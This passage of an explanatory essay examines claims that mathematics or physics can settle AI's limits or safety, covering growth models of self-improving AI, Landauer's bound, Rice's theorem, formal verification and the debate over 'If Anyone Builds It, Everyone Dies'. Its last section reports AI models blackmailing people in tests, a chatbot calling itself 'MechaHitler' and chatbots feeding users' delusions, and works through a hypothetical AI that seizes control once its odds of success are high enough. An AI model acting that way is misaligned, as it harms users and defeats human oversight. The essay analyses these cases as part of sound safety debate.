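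The Ingenia theorem does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It needs only the weaker assumption that NP-hard problems can't be solved in a time like *n*² or *n*³, and OpenAI's algorithm is far slower than that. The algorithm also doesn't speed up other well-known NP problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Hirahara's paper illustrates the difference between the two assumptions. Rahul Ilango had used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to show that a certain problem about the smallest circuit for a partly specified function is hard. That argument has lost its support, but Hirahara had already shown that the same problem is NP-hard, so there is still good reason to think it has no fast algorithm.

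The modest assumption gives a weaker conclusion, though. Van Rooij and colleagues write that learning human behaviour would take an "astronomical" amount of time or data at realistic sizes, but NP-hardness does not imply that. An algorithm that takes *n*^(log log *n*) steps does not count as fast in theory, because the exponent grows without limit. But for *n* = 1,000 it takes about ten billion steps, which a laptop can do in seconds. To show that learning takes an astronomical amount of time or data at a given size, one needs a more specific assumption about how quickly that amount grows, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis was the best-known assumption of that kind.

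### A world that does not repeat itself

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, the German entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the American philosopher Barry Smith argue without using complexity theory that artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, is mathematically impossible. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, an essay dated 9 October, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend this claim against recent progress. They hold that people and their surroundings are complex systems, which change, interact and have no stable set of possible states, and that mathematics can model such systems only in part. They conclude that computers, which run mathematical models, can't reproduce what these systems do.

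Landgrebe and Smith use a theorem about ergodic processes, which the American mathematician George Birkhoff proved in 1931. In an ergodic process, the average over a long record of one case equals the average over a large number of cases at one moment. Their example of a process that isn't ergodic comes from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6 in each round, with equal probability. These average 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of gamblers grows by 5 per cent a round. But one gain and one loss together multiply a gambler's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a fall of about 5 per cent a round. After 100 rounds, gamblers who started with £100 will have over £13,000 on average, because a few were very lucky, but a typical gambler will have about 50 pence.

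A learning program is in a similar position if its training data come from such a process. The mathematical guarantees of machine learning usually assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this assumption never holds in human life, so good performance in training guarantees nothing about later performance.

Landgrebe and Smith are right about the guarantee, but a machine without one may still work. People have no such guarantee either, and Landgrebe and Smith say the human brain responds well to such situations without preparation. They consider themselves strict materialists, so they think some physical process in the brain achieves this. Birkhoff's theorem gives no reason why a process in a computer could not achieve it too.

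They answer that nobody could obtain the necessary model, because simulating a brain exactly would require knowing the state of about 10²⁶ particles and of everything that interacts with them. That does seem hopeless, but a machine can match human abilities without being a copy of a human. Nor does anybody have to write down the model in advance, since training produced AlphaFold's weights without a theory of how proteins fold.

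Landgrebe and Smith make a better point about the theorem that a wide enough network can approximate any continuous function. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them, and it applies only to a fixed function on a bounded range of inputs. So it can't prove that machines will match people, but its limits also leave open whether they could, a question Landgrebe and Smith claim to have settled.

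Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail when tested on new material that developers couldn't have trained them on, because they think a machine can't handle any sequence of tokens missing from its training data. Taken literally, this claim is false. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens, far more than any training data could include, and chatbots handle new sequences every day. Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean that machines will fail at new kinds of problem.

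A week after the essay's date, an Anthropic research model found the core of its 3-SAT algorithm without human input, according to Tamindir. Most experts had believed that no such algorithm existed, so it can't have been in the training data. Mint counts hundreds of long-standing open problems that AI has helped solve since September 2026. These results also avoid the problems with benchmarks that Landgrebe and Smith describe, since a model can't have memorized a proof that nobody had found. Landgrebe and Smith cite an OpenAI audit of 138 programming problems from a popular test, which found material flaws in 59 per cent and signs that several companies' models had seen some of the answers.

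They could reply that mathematics has fixed rules, and that their argument is about open-ended life among other people. This is fair, since a model that proves theorems might still be useless at running a hospital ward. But then the evidence has to come from how well machines do in wards and offices. In their essay, they blame AI-written code for costly outages, but they also say in a footnote that language models are very effective in software engineering if people review the output carefully.

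Experts have underestimated machines before. In 2022 Fortnow wrote that machine learning seemed unable to learn simple arithmetic and was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, he admits he failed to imagine that AI models would be finding the proofs themselves in less than five years. His 2022 doubt reasonably summarized what machines could do at the time, but he had not presented it as a theorem.

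### What a proof would have to contain

Claude has produced a good example of a successful impossibility proof. A square grid of four numbers, *a* and *b* above *c* and *d*, has the determinant *ad* − *bc* and the permanent *ad* + *bc*. For a 13 by 13 grid, each is a sum of more than six billion terms. Mathematicians have long known a shortcut for the determinant, and in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that there is none for the permanent. Claude wrote a proof that he was right, and it passed a step-by-step check by computer, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. No circuit made of additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the grid's size. The proof defines the machines and the task exactly, and it covers every machine of that kind, including those nobody has thought of.

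A theorem showing that AI cannot match human intelligence would have to define machines broadly enough to include the ones people will actually build. A theorem about a network that reads its input once would not cover a system that also writes programs, looks things up and continues to learn. The definition would also have to limit time and memory, because otherwise Block's enormous table would be a counterexample. Ruling out every machine within those limits is very difficult. Fortnow writes that to prove P differs from NP, one would have to show that every possible set of weights, and every other efficient algorithm, fails on a problem like finding groups of friends. He doesn't expect to see such a proof in his lifetime. A reader objected under his post that the Kepler conjecture once looked just as hopeless, because a proof had to rule out every way of packing spheres, but mathematicians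 eventually proved it.

A theorem showing that machines cannot match human intelligence would have to concern a task that people can do. Even a proof that P differs from NP would not be enough, since people can't find large groups of mutual friends quickly either. Computational Complexity also notes that P could differ from NP while neural networks work well on the problems we care about. The theorem would need a mathematical description of human abilities, which Guerzhoy found missing from the Ingenia theorem, and would have to show that machines cannot match those abilities at realistic problem sizes, not just as *n* goes to infinity. Any unproved assumption would need better support than the Exponential Time Hypothesis turned out to have.

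The proof would also have to show why it doesn't apply to brains. A brain is a physical system of limited size that learns from limited experience, so a theorem that ruled out human abilities for every such system would rule out people. Of those discussed here, Penrose made the most serious attempt to meet this requirement. He proposed that the brain uses a physical process that no computer can simulate, and he and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff looked for it in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside nerve cells. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the quantum states this proposal requires would break down there in less than a ten-trillionth of a second, far too soon to affect a thought. Hameroff and his colleagues dispute the calculation, and settling the matter would require measuring what happens inside the cells.

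## Can mathematics or physics settle whether AI will run away or be safe?

DeBoer complains that nobody has equations for the singularity. Modellers do have equations for it, and the simplest takes one line. Let *I* be the capability of the best AI system on some agreed scale, and suppose that AI systems do the research that improves AI. The speed of improvement then depends on how capable the systems already are:

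d*I*/d*t* = *cI*^*k*

Here *t* is time and *c* sets the initial pace. Doubling *I* multiplies the speed of progress by 2^*k*, so the exponent *k* determines how much each gain speeds up the next. If *k* is between 0 and 1, *I* keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year. If *k* is 1, the percentage stays the same, which is exponential growth. If *k* is above 1, the percentage rises, and *I* reaches infinity in a finite time.

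If *I* starts at 1, the solution is *I*^(1−*k*) = 1 + (1 − *k*)*ct*, except that for *k* = 1 it is *I* = *e*^(*ct*). With *c* = 0.1 a year, we get these values:

| Years | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

After five years the values in the three columns are still close together, and someone whose measurements had an error of 10 per cent could hardly tell which column those measurements fit.

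Nobody disputes the mathematics. People disagree about whether AI research follows the equation and, if it does, what *k* is.

### Returns to research

One way to estimate *k* comes from the economics of innovation. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, start from a model in which the quality of AI software, *A*, improves at the rate

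d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*β*) *E*^*λ*.

*E* is the amount of research labour, the exponent *λ* measures how much extra researchers help, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* grows in proportion to *A*. The equation then has the same form as the first, with *k* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. Progress runs away if *λ* is larger than *β*, because the added researchers then more than make up for ideas getting harder to find.

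Chan and colleagues take their estimates from the research group Epoch AI. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill looked at three subfields of AI and got central values of *λ*/*β* between 1.2 and 1.9. On average *λ* was 1.40 and *β* was 1.01, which gives a *k* of 1.39. Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of software quality would then take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took four and a half months, AI would be advancing ten times as fast as it does now after about 17 months.

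These numbers are very uncertain. The 90 per cent intervals for *λ*/*β* run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so in two of the three subfields the data are compatible with progress that gradually dies out. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting published authors. Their data also come from years when computing power grew enormously, and Chan and colleagues warn that some of the progress credited to researchers may be due to hardware.

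The value of *λ* is a reason to take that warning seriously. In the standard model, as Toby Ord explains it, *λ* is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. A *λ* of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6. If we reduce *λ* to 1 and leave *β* alone, *k* falls to 0.99, which is too low for a runaway. If we also reduce *β* in proportion, *k* is 1.28, which is high enough. Ho and Whitfill themselves describe the data and assumptions in this debate as shakier than most people realize.

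Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI laboratories have already crossed the threshold. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips if each extra point on the index made research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent, based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work, and think it is rising. This is consistent with the estimate of 1.39, which assumes that AI does all the research.

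*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, similar to the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. Above a threshold, each improvement more than replaces itself with further improvement. An epidemic can cross its threshold while cases are still few, and a town below the threshold can have many cases because travellers keep bringing the disease in. Likewise, AI progress can become self-amplifying before anyone notices an acceleration, or be fast only because companies spend a lot on it. The steep fall in OpenAI's losses during 2026 therefore does not show whether AI research has crossed the threshold.

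A shortage of computing power could also stop a runaway. Researchers need chips for their experiments, and a million AI researchers with one chip between them would mostly wait. Economists often describe such a combination with the formula

*F* = (½*K*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*),

where *F* is research output, *K* is computing power for experiments, *L* is labour, and *ρ* is negative if each is of little use without the other. Let *K* and *L* both start at 1, and let *L* grow without limit while *K* stays put. The term in *L* vanishes, and *F* can't rise above (½)^(1/*ρ*). For *ρ* = −0.2 that is 32, which agrees with the figure of about 30 in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* Even an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers would speed up progress only that much. But the result depends heavily on *ρ*. For *ρ* = −1 the limit is a factor of 2,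 and for *ρ* = −0.1 it is 1,024.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) use the same kind of formula in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* to estimate how well labour can replace computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Much depends on whether researchers can test an idea on a small model or need experiments that grow with the largest models. According to Chan and colleagues' summary of the data, a runaway driven by software alone is impossible if researchers need the large experiments.

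### One improvement at a time

The equation also treats improvement as continuous, but real AI systems improve in steps. Somebody has an idea, tests it, trains a new model and puts it to work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this changes what the mathematics implies. If the system in the last column of the table improves only once a year, adding 0.1 × *I*^1.5 each time, *I* is about 53 after 20 years. It goes on to grow faster than any exponential, but it never reaches infinity on a finite date, because a finite number of finite steps can't add up to infinity.

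Ord proves that reaching an infinite result in a finite time requires the time per step to shrink towards zero quickly enough. If the steps take a year, half a year, a quarter and so on, infinitely many of them fit into two years. He thinks it very unlikely that anyone can shorten the steps indefinitely. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more. Ord expects growth to accelerate for a period, then become exponential at a faster rate than before, and finally level off.

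He doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, so his theorem does not refute their views. A factor of 53 would already be alarming. But the theorem removes the simple equation's most dramatic prediction without requiring any new data about AI.

Ord also asks what the variable measures. Elo ratings in chess are the logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of winning, so programs that gain the same number of Elo points each year are improving exponentially when measured by those odds. In the growth equation, a *k* of 1 on one scale becomes a *k* of 0 on its logarithm. The value of *k* for intelligence therefore depends on the scale, and nobody has found one with the standing of Kelvin's scale for temperature. Chan and colleagues can avoid this problem by measuring how many AI workers a given set of chips can run, but Ord points out that their model then describes an explosion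 of labour rather than of intelligence. A million copies of a mediocre researcher might never have an idea that one brilliant researcher would have.

Some measures of an AI system could even reach infinity without the system changing much. Suppose we measure a system by the average time between its mistakes on some kind of task. When the system stops making mistakes, that time becomes infinite, but its success rate has only reached 100 per cent.

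### A test of research taste

Several of these models need an estimate of how well AI systems choose experiments. A researcher who learns as much from one experiment as a colleague learns from two needs half the computing power. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured this skill directly. They wrote eight research tasks, which they keep secret so that no AI system can train on them. In a separate sample task that they published, the goal is to choose the best training text from a large pool of web pages in nine languages. The AI system under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip.

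They also recruited 24 human experts, had at least two attempt each task under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt as the standard. That standard required 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average attempt cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for a human. Among the leading models, this efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

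The acceleration depends on the measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared final scores without accounting for the computing time each model had used, they found no acceleration, and the scores doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Both results can be correct, because a model may reach a good solution much sooner than its predecessor and then improve on it only slightly.

The tasks were also easier than frontier research because each came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn removed the score from four tasks, the two models they tried became about half as efficient, though with so few tasks this could be chance. They also had an AI model classify 540 of the solutions by originality. Most either followed a known recipe or combined published methods, and none contained a wholly new component. The same was true of the human experts' solutions.

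Jaffe and Sherburn then put their doubling time into two existing models. In the AI Futures Model, the share of simulated futures in which improving research taste alone produces a runaway rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and the median arrival of superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, progress would sustain itself across most of the plausible range of returns to research if AI ran the whole laboratory. If a third of the spending still went to human researchers, it would do so only in the upper half of that range, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30 per cent of the budget. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations. A measurement on eight tasks moved the median arrival date by more than a year and a half, so the models can settle little without better data.

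### Perpetual motion

Some people hope that physics can rule out runaway AI regardless of the data. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, calls the promise of superintelligence "just as silly as the promise of perpetual motion" in a November 2025 blog post, *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game*. He imagines the car makers of 1925 investing heavily in a car that needs no fuel. In a footnote, he limits the comparison to a "superintelligence singularity".

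The second law of thermodynamics is a good model for an argument of this kind. A ship that took heat from the sea and turned all of it into work would not create energy from nothing, but it would reduce total entropy (roughly, a measure of how widely energy is spread out), which the second law rules out. As with Carnot's limit, a patent examiner can reject the ship without looking at its engine.

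Lawrence has not yet shown that a self-improving AI would break such a law. A car that runs without fuel would get work from nothing, but an AI laboratory takes in electricity, chips and data. Living things have become more complex for billions of years without violating the second law, because the Sun supplies them with energy. The comparison is fair for a machine whose intelligence becomes infinite, since a finite world can't hold infinite information, but it doesn't rule out a machine a thousand times as capable as today's.

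Lawrence is working on a theory that might supply the missing step. He describes an "inaccessible game", a system that no outside observer can extract information from, and assumes that the sum of the entropies of its separate parts stays constant. From this he derives how the system should evolve from order towards disorder. He admits that the work is far from its goal and probably contains mistakes. In *Information and Intelligence*, a talk to a student society in October 2026, Lawrence (2026) put the comparison with perpetual motion as a question and said that everything else would collapse if the assumption about entropy was flawed.

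### The price of forgetting a bit

The best-known link between physics and computation began with a puzzle. In 1867 the Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being who guards a door between two boxes of gas. It lets fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other, so one box heats up and the other cools down without any work, against the second law. The usual answer today comes from Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, and his colleague Charles Bennett. The demon has to remember which molecules are fast, and it must eventually erase its memory to make room. In 1961 Landauer argued that erasing one bit in surroundings at temperature *T* releases at least this much heat:

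*k*B*T* ln 2

Here *k*B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvins, about the temperature of a warm room, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A human brain uses about 20 watts. At Landauer's minimum, that is enough power to erase 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁵ connections between nerve cells, and an average one passes on roughly one signal a second. If each signal erased one bit, the brain would use about seven million times the minimum. The chip in Jaffe and Sherburn's experiment draws up to 700 watts and can do about 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. If each operation erased 32 bits, the chip would use nearly eight million times the minimum. Landauer's bound therefore does not rule out a machine that computes far more than a brain on the same power. These estimates are rough, but they could be wrong by a factor of a thousand without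 changing that conclusion.

The bound also applies only to erasing information. Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle do any calculation in reversible steps and so avoid most of the erasing. The number of bits erased is also a poor measure of intelligence, since a computer that fills its memory with random numbers and then wipes it can erase as many bits as one that proves a theorem.

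Norton, the philosopher who denies that falsifiability distinguishes science from non-science, also denies that information and thermodynamics are fundamentally connected. In papers since 2005 he has argued that the standard proofs of Landauer's bound contain a mistake. A memory cell can be modeled as a box with one molecule, which represents 0 in the left half and 1 in the right. The proofs treat a cell with unknown contents like a gas that fills the whole box, and the factor ln 2 comes from compressing the gas into one half. Norton objects that the molecule was in one half all along, and that our ignorance of which half is not a physical property of the box.

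He thinks the real thermodynamic limit comes from the random jostling that Perrin studied. At the scale of molecules, any process can run backwards by chance. Making a step 20 times as likely to have finished as to be back at the start requires creating entropy of *k*B ln 20, or about 3*k*B. That is over four times Landauer's figure of 0.69*k*B, and it applies to every step, whether or not the step erases anything.

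In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues in Lyon tested Landauer's bound with a glass bead two thousandths of a millimetre across. A laser held the bead in one of two positions in water, so its position stored one bit. They erased the bit by driving the bead to one side, and the more slowly they did this, the closer the heat released came to *k*B*T* ln 2. Most physicists regard the bound as confirmed. A follower of Norton can object that the team counted only the heat from the bead, and that the laser and its controls gave off vastly more. If Norton is right, a theory like Lawrence's, which derives a counterpart of Landauer's bound from information alone, would not describe a law of nature. The forecasts about AI would not change, because on either view the minimum energy is far below what today's machines use.

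### Why no program can check every program

Mathematics has a firmer result about safety, which starts from Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Suppose a program, *H*, could do this. We could then write another, *D*, which takes the text of a program and uses *H* to check whether that program stops when given its own text. If *H* outputs yes, *D* runs forever, and if *H* outputs no, *D* stops. Given its own text, *D* would stop if and only if it didn't stop. This is a contradiction, so *H* can't exist.

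Suppose a company had a perfect safety checker that could decide, for any program, whether it would ever email customers' passwords to a stranger. For any program *P*, we could write a new program that first runs *P* in a sealed simulation and then emails the passwords to a stranger. The new program emails the passwords if and only if *P* stops, so we could use the checker to find out whether *P* stops. Nothing can do this for every *P*, so the perfect checker can't exist either.

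The same construction works with almost any behaviour in place of the email. The American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved the general result in 1953. If a property concerns what programs do rather than how they are written, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can correctly decide for every program whether that program has the property. So if "safe" describes what an AI system does, there can be no general test for it.

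Rice's theorem applies only to a checker that must always give a correct answer about every possible program, so a particular program may still be easy to check. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so a checker could in principle go through them all, but one gigabyte of memory alone has about 2 to the power of eight billion states, too many to check in practice. A language model does a fixed number of operations to produce one word and then stops, but an AI agent that keeps writing notes, running programs and reading the results is much closer to the programs the theorem covers.

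In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Gabriel Melo and colleagues accept the theorem but reply that designers don't have to allow every possible program. Designers can start from a limited set of operations proved to be aligned, combine them only in ways that preserve alignment, and require that the system always stops after a finite number of steps. Safety would then come from the design, so nobody would have to test for it afterwards.

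Programmers already work this way on a small scale. The Linux operating system lets users load small programs into its core only if a checker can establish that they will finish and will touch only permitted memory. The checker rejects some harmless programs that it can't verify, and programmers then rewrite them. Rice's theorem allows this because the checker can reject any program it can't verify.

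It is much less clear that anyone can build a capable AI system this way. Nobody knows a set of provably aligned operations that could be combined into a chatbot, and training produces weights that no one designed. A guarantee that the system will stop also offers little safety, since a program can empty a bank account in less than a second and then stop.

### A proof that safety is impossible

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) goes much further than Rice and argues that safe, highly capable AI is a logical contradiction. He says people use machine learning because they cannot write down all the rules for a complicated task. But to teach a system safety, he argues, they would need examples covering every rule, and they could not produce those examples without first writing down the rules.

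This argument would also rule out machines that recognize cats. Nobody can write down the rules for telling a cat from a dog, yet networks learn the difference from examples that cover a tiny fraction of possible pictures. The networks sometimes fail, so Yao could fairly say that learning from examples gives no guarantee, but that is a weaker claim than saying there is a contradiction.

Yao adds five mathematical arguments. The boldest is that safe systems have "measure zero", which means that a network with randomly chosen weights would have exactly zero chance of being safe. A tiny network shows that this can't be true in general. Suppose the network turns an input *x* between 0 and 1 into the output max(0, *wx* + *b*), and any output above 1 is harmful. If *w* is between −0.1 and 0.1 and *b* is between 0.4 and 0.6, the output always stays between 0.3 and 0.7, so all weights in those ranges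 are safe. The chance of picking such weights at random is small but not zero.

Yao's proof that safe networks have measure zero contains an error. He argues that a small change to the weights can always make a safe network unsafe, but this holds only for networks at the edge of the safe region. His simulation also conflicts with the claim. He sampled 50,000 simple systems at random, and 186 of them (0.372 per cent) fell below his threshold for danger. If safe systems had measure zero, he should have found none.

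Yao can instead argue that safety depends on facts about the world that the system never receives, in which case perhaps no setting of the weights is safe. But a person without those facts would be no safer, and a designer could give the system the missing information or have it ask for it. Even if safe systems are extremely rare, that does not make them impossible to find. Networks that translate Chinese are also extremely rare among random settings of the weights, but training finds them because it does not search at random.

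Yao's argument about checking is stronger. He shows that deciding whether a system is safe for every input is as hard as deciding whether a logical formula is true for every assignment of its variables. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method can do this in all cases. But as with learning, a hard family of problems can contain many easy ones. Yao answers that worst cases matter more for a capable AI, which may search for situations where its safeguards fail. That is a good reason to demand safety for every input, but it does not show that every system is hard to check. Developers could refuse to use systems that are hard to check.

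He is also right that testing alone can't establish very low rates of failure. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails no more than once in a million uses, we would need about three million trials without a failure. For once in a billion, we would need about three billion. Yao points out that a system making a thousand decisions a second would reach a billion in less than 12 days. Airlines deal with rare disasters partly by other means, such as training pilots on simulated engine failures, but somebody has to have thought of the failure beforehand.

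His remaining arguments are that safety rules contain too much information for any network to store, and that training for capability generally makes a system less safe. Both are claims about real networks, and experiments could test the second. Researchers could calculate which small changes to a network's weights make it more capable and which make it safer, then check how often the two conflict.

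### What people can prove about a program today

Formal verification means proving that a program meets a precise specification for every input, with a computer checking the proof. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Sydney did this for seL4, the small core of an operating system. The program had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years. The proof ruled out whole classes of errors that attackers commonly exploit, but it assumed that the processor works as described. In 2018 researchers revealed that many processors leak secrets through the timing of their operations, a route the proof did not cover.

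Verifiers can also prove things about small neural networks. Take a network that computes max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 1). Proving that its output never exceeds 1 requires only three cases: the output is 0 if *x* is below 0, *x* if *x* is between 0 and 1, and 1 if *x* is above 1. These cases cover infinitely many inputs, which no amount of testing could do. But each max(0, ·) unit can be on or off, so a network with 300 of them may have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 10⁹⁰.

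In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified networks of that size with a program called Reluplex, which avoids checking most cases individually by ruling out many at once. The networks were prototypes for a system that warns drones of collisions. They proved, for example, that under certain conditions a network would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. Later tools can verify much larger networks that recognize pictures, usually by proving that a tiny change to a particular picture will not change its label. Nobody has proved a property like honesty for a large language model.

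The size of the models is only part of the difficulty. A proof also needs a specification, which is easy to get wrong. For example, if we specify only that a program for sorting a list of names must produce output in alphabetical order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification. We also have to require that the output contain the same names as the input.

With a complete specification, people can safely use code from an AI system they do not trust. They can have the system supply a proof that the code meets the specification, then check the proof with a small, well-understood program. A proof that passes this check is valid whatever the system's aims are. AI models can now write long computer-checked proofs, so this could become a practical way to get secure software. The method works for sorting names and could work for an operating system or a cipher, but nobody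 knows how to write the specification for an AI system that runs a company without harming anyone.

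## Can predictions about advanced AI be tested before it exists?

Nobody has proved that advanced AI would be safe or that it would be dangerous, so people on both sides argue from the systems that already exist. The best-known dispute of this kind is about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its authors, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which Yudkowsky helped to found. They make much of their case through parables and a long story about an AI called Sable. Without the stories, it has roughly five premises:

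1. Developers will be able to build a superintelligence with methods like today's, and they will do so unless somebody stops them.
2. These methods shape how an AI behaves in training, but they don't let anyone control what it ends up wanting.
3. Almost anything it might end up wanting would lead it to kill people as a side effect, for example by using resources they need to live.
4. People could not stop it, because it would be far better than they are at planning, persuasion and inventing technology.
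5. Engineers can test safety methods only on an AI too weak to defeat people, and the methods then have to work the first time on one that is strong enough.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Their argument needs all five premises, so mild doubts about each one add up. If a reader gives each premise an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. An experiment that bears on one premise can therefore change this estimate even if nobody builds a superintelligence.

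Most of the dispute is about whether developers can control an AI's preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to natural selection, which favoured ancestors who left more descendants. A taste for sweet and fatty food helped those ancestors survive, and their descendants invented ice cream. Somebody who knew only what natural selection favoured would have had trouble predicting that. They argue that an AI's mature preferences will likewise be practically impossible to predict and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

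### The charge against the book

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, replied in November 2025. They think the book's theory should predict something about weaker systems, because it is about training methods that developers already use. They say it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as evidence, but if the theory makes predictions only about future superintelligence, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable". Their standard is stricter than Popper's, which requires only that some conceivable observation could conflict with a claim.

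Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence in an online appendix, which lists six cases that they think fit their theory of "alien drives". These include Claude Opus 4 blackmailing people in tests, Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and chatbots driving users to delusion. Barnett and his colleagues answer that all of this behaviour is recognizably human (Hitler, for example, was a real person) and fits a theory of "human drives" better. But a model that learned from human writing will misbehave in ways that resemble something people have written about, whatever is going on inside it. The human-drives theory also explains these cases only after the fact. And as a commenter noted under a repost of the essay, a superintelligence with ordinary selfish human aims could be dangerous too.

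The two sides also disagree about what good behaviour shows. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its aims, because developers trained it over and over until it sounded friendly. The Mechanize founders compare this to suspecting a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office of trying to poison everyone. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, shows what is wrong with the comparison:

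odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | hostile) / P(evidence | friendly)

A poisoner and a generous colleague would both bring cookies, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the cookies hardly change the odds that the colleague is a poisoner. We trust the colleague because we have known many colleagues and almost none were poisoners. With superintelligence, people disagree about the prior odds.

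If training discourages bad behaviour, that behaviour can be more informative than good behaviour. A cashier who steals while the manager is watching tells the manager more than one who doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore consistently give more weight to the blackmail than to the friendliness, as long as they also say how much blackmail their theory predicts.

Barnett and his colleagues also criticize the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns in its lifetime, while training adjusts every weight in a network directly. They think training is more like a human upbringing. A child who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too. Another commenter objected that this exaggerates developers' control. Developers can change every weight, but only through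 a scoring and updating rule simple enough to fit easily into DNA, and they choose that rule largely by seeing what works.

### Replies from the book's side

One reply is that an argument can be good evidence even if nobody can test its conclusion yet. The blog Planned Obsolescence gives the example of Svante Arrhenius, who estimated in 1896 how much human emissions of carbon dioxide would warm the Earth, probably about eighty years before there was a scientific consensus. Arrhenius was right to trust his argument, but he also had measurements of how much heat carbon dioxide and water vapour absorb, so he could check the parts of his argument long before anyone could test its conclusion.

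Others reply that the feared behaviour may appear only in very capable systems. Suppose an AI values cooperating with people at 10, seizing control at 100 and a failed attempt at 0. It will try to seize control only if its chance of success is above 10 per cent. Tests of versions with chances of 0.1, 1 and 5 per cent would show only cooperation, and nobody could predict from these results that a version with an 11 per cent chance would try to seize control.

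The Mechanize founders answer that there is a long range between being powerless and being able to take over the world. Microsoft, for example, is hard to shut down but can't wipe out humanity. They expect AI systems to pass through this range slowly enough for people to notice problems and fix them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. In the example above, an AI that values cooperation at only 1 would attempt a takeover at a 2 per cent chance of success, and so would one that mistakes 2 per cent for 20. If many systems with different aims and judgment pass through the middle of the range, some of them should try too early and fail visibly. The absence of such attempts would therefore be evidence against the book, unless every system judges its chances well and has much the same aims.

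Yudkowsky has long argued that an end point can be easier to predict than the path to it. For example, anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat an amateur without knowing which moves it will make. People are confident about that result because they have seen such programs win thousands of games. A forecast that a superintelligence would win needs other support, because no superintelligence exists yet to observe.

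Yudkowsky has also made forecasts with dates. In early 2022, he and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who expected AI to progress more smoothly, each estimated the probability that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano gave it 8 per cent and Yudkowsky more than 16. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, which was enough for gold. Yudkowsky had given this outcome at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result favours him by about two to one. This is weak evidence about how fast AI improves, and it doesn't test predictions about what goals AI will have.

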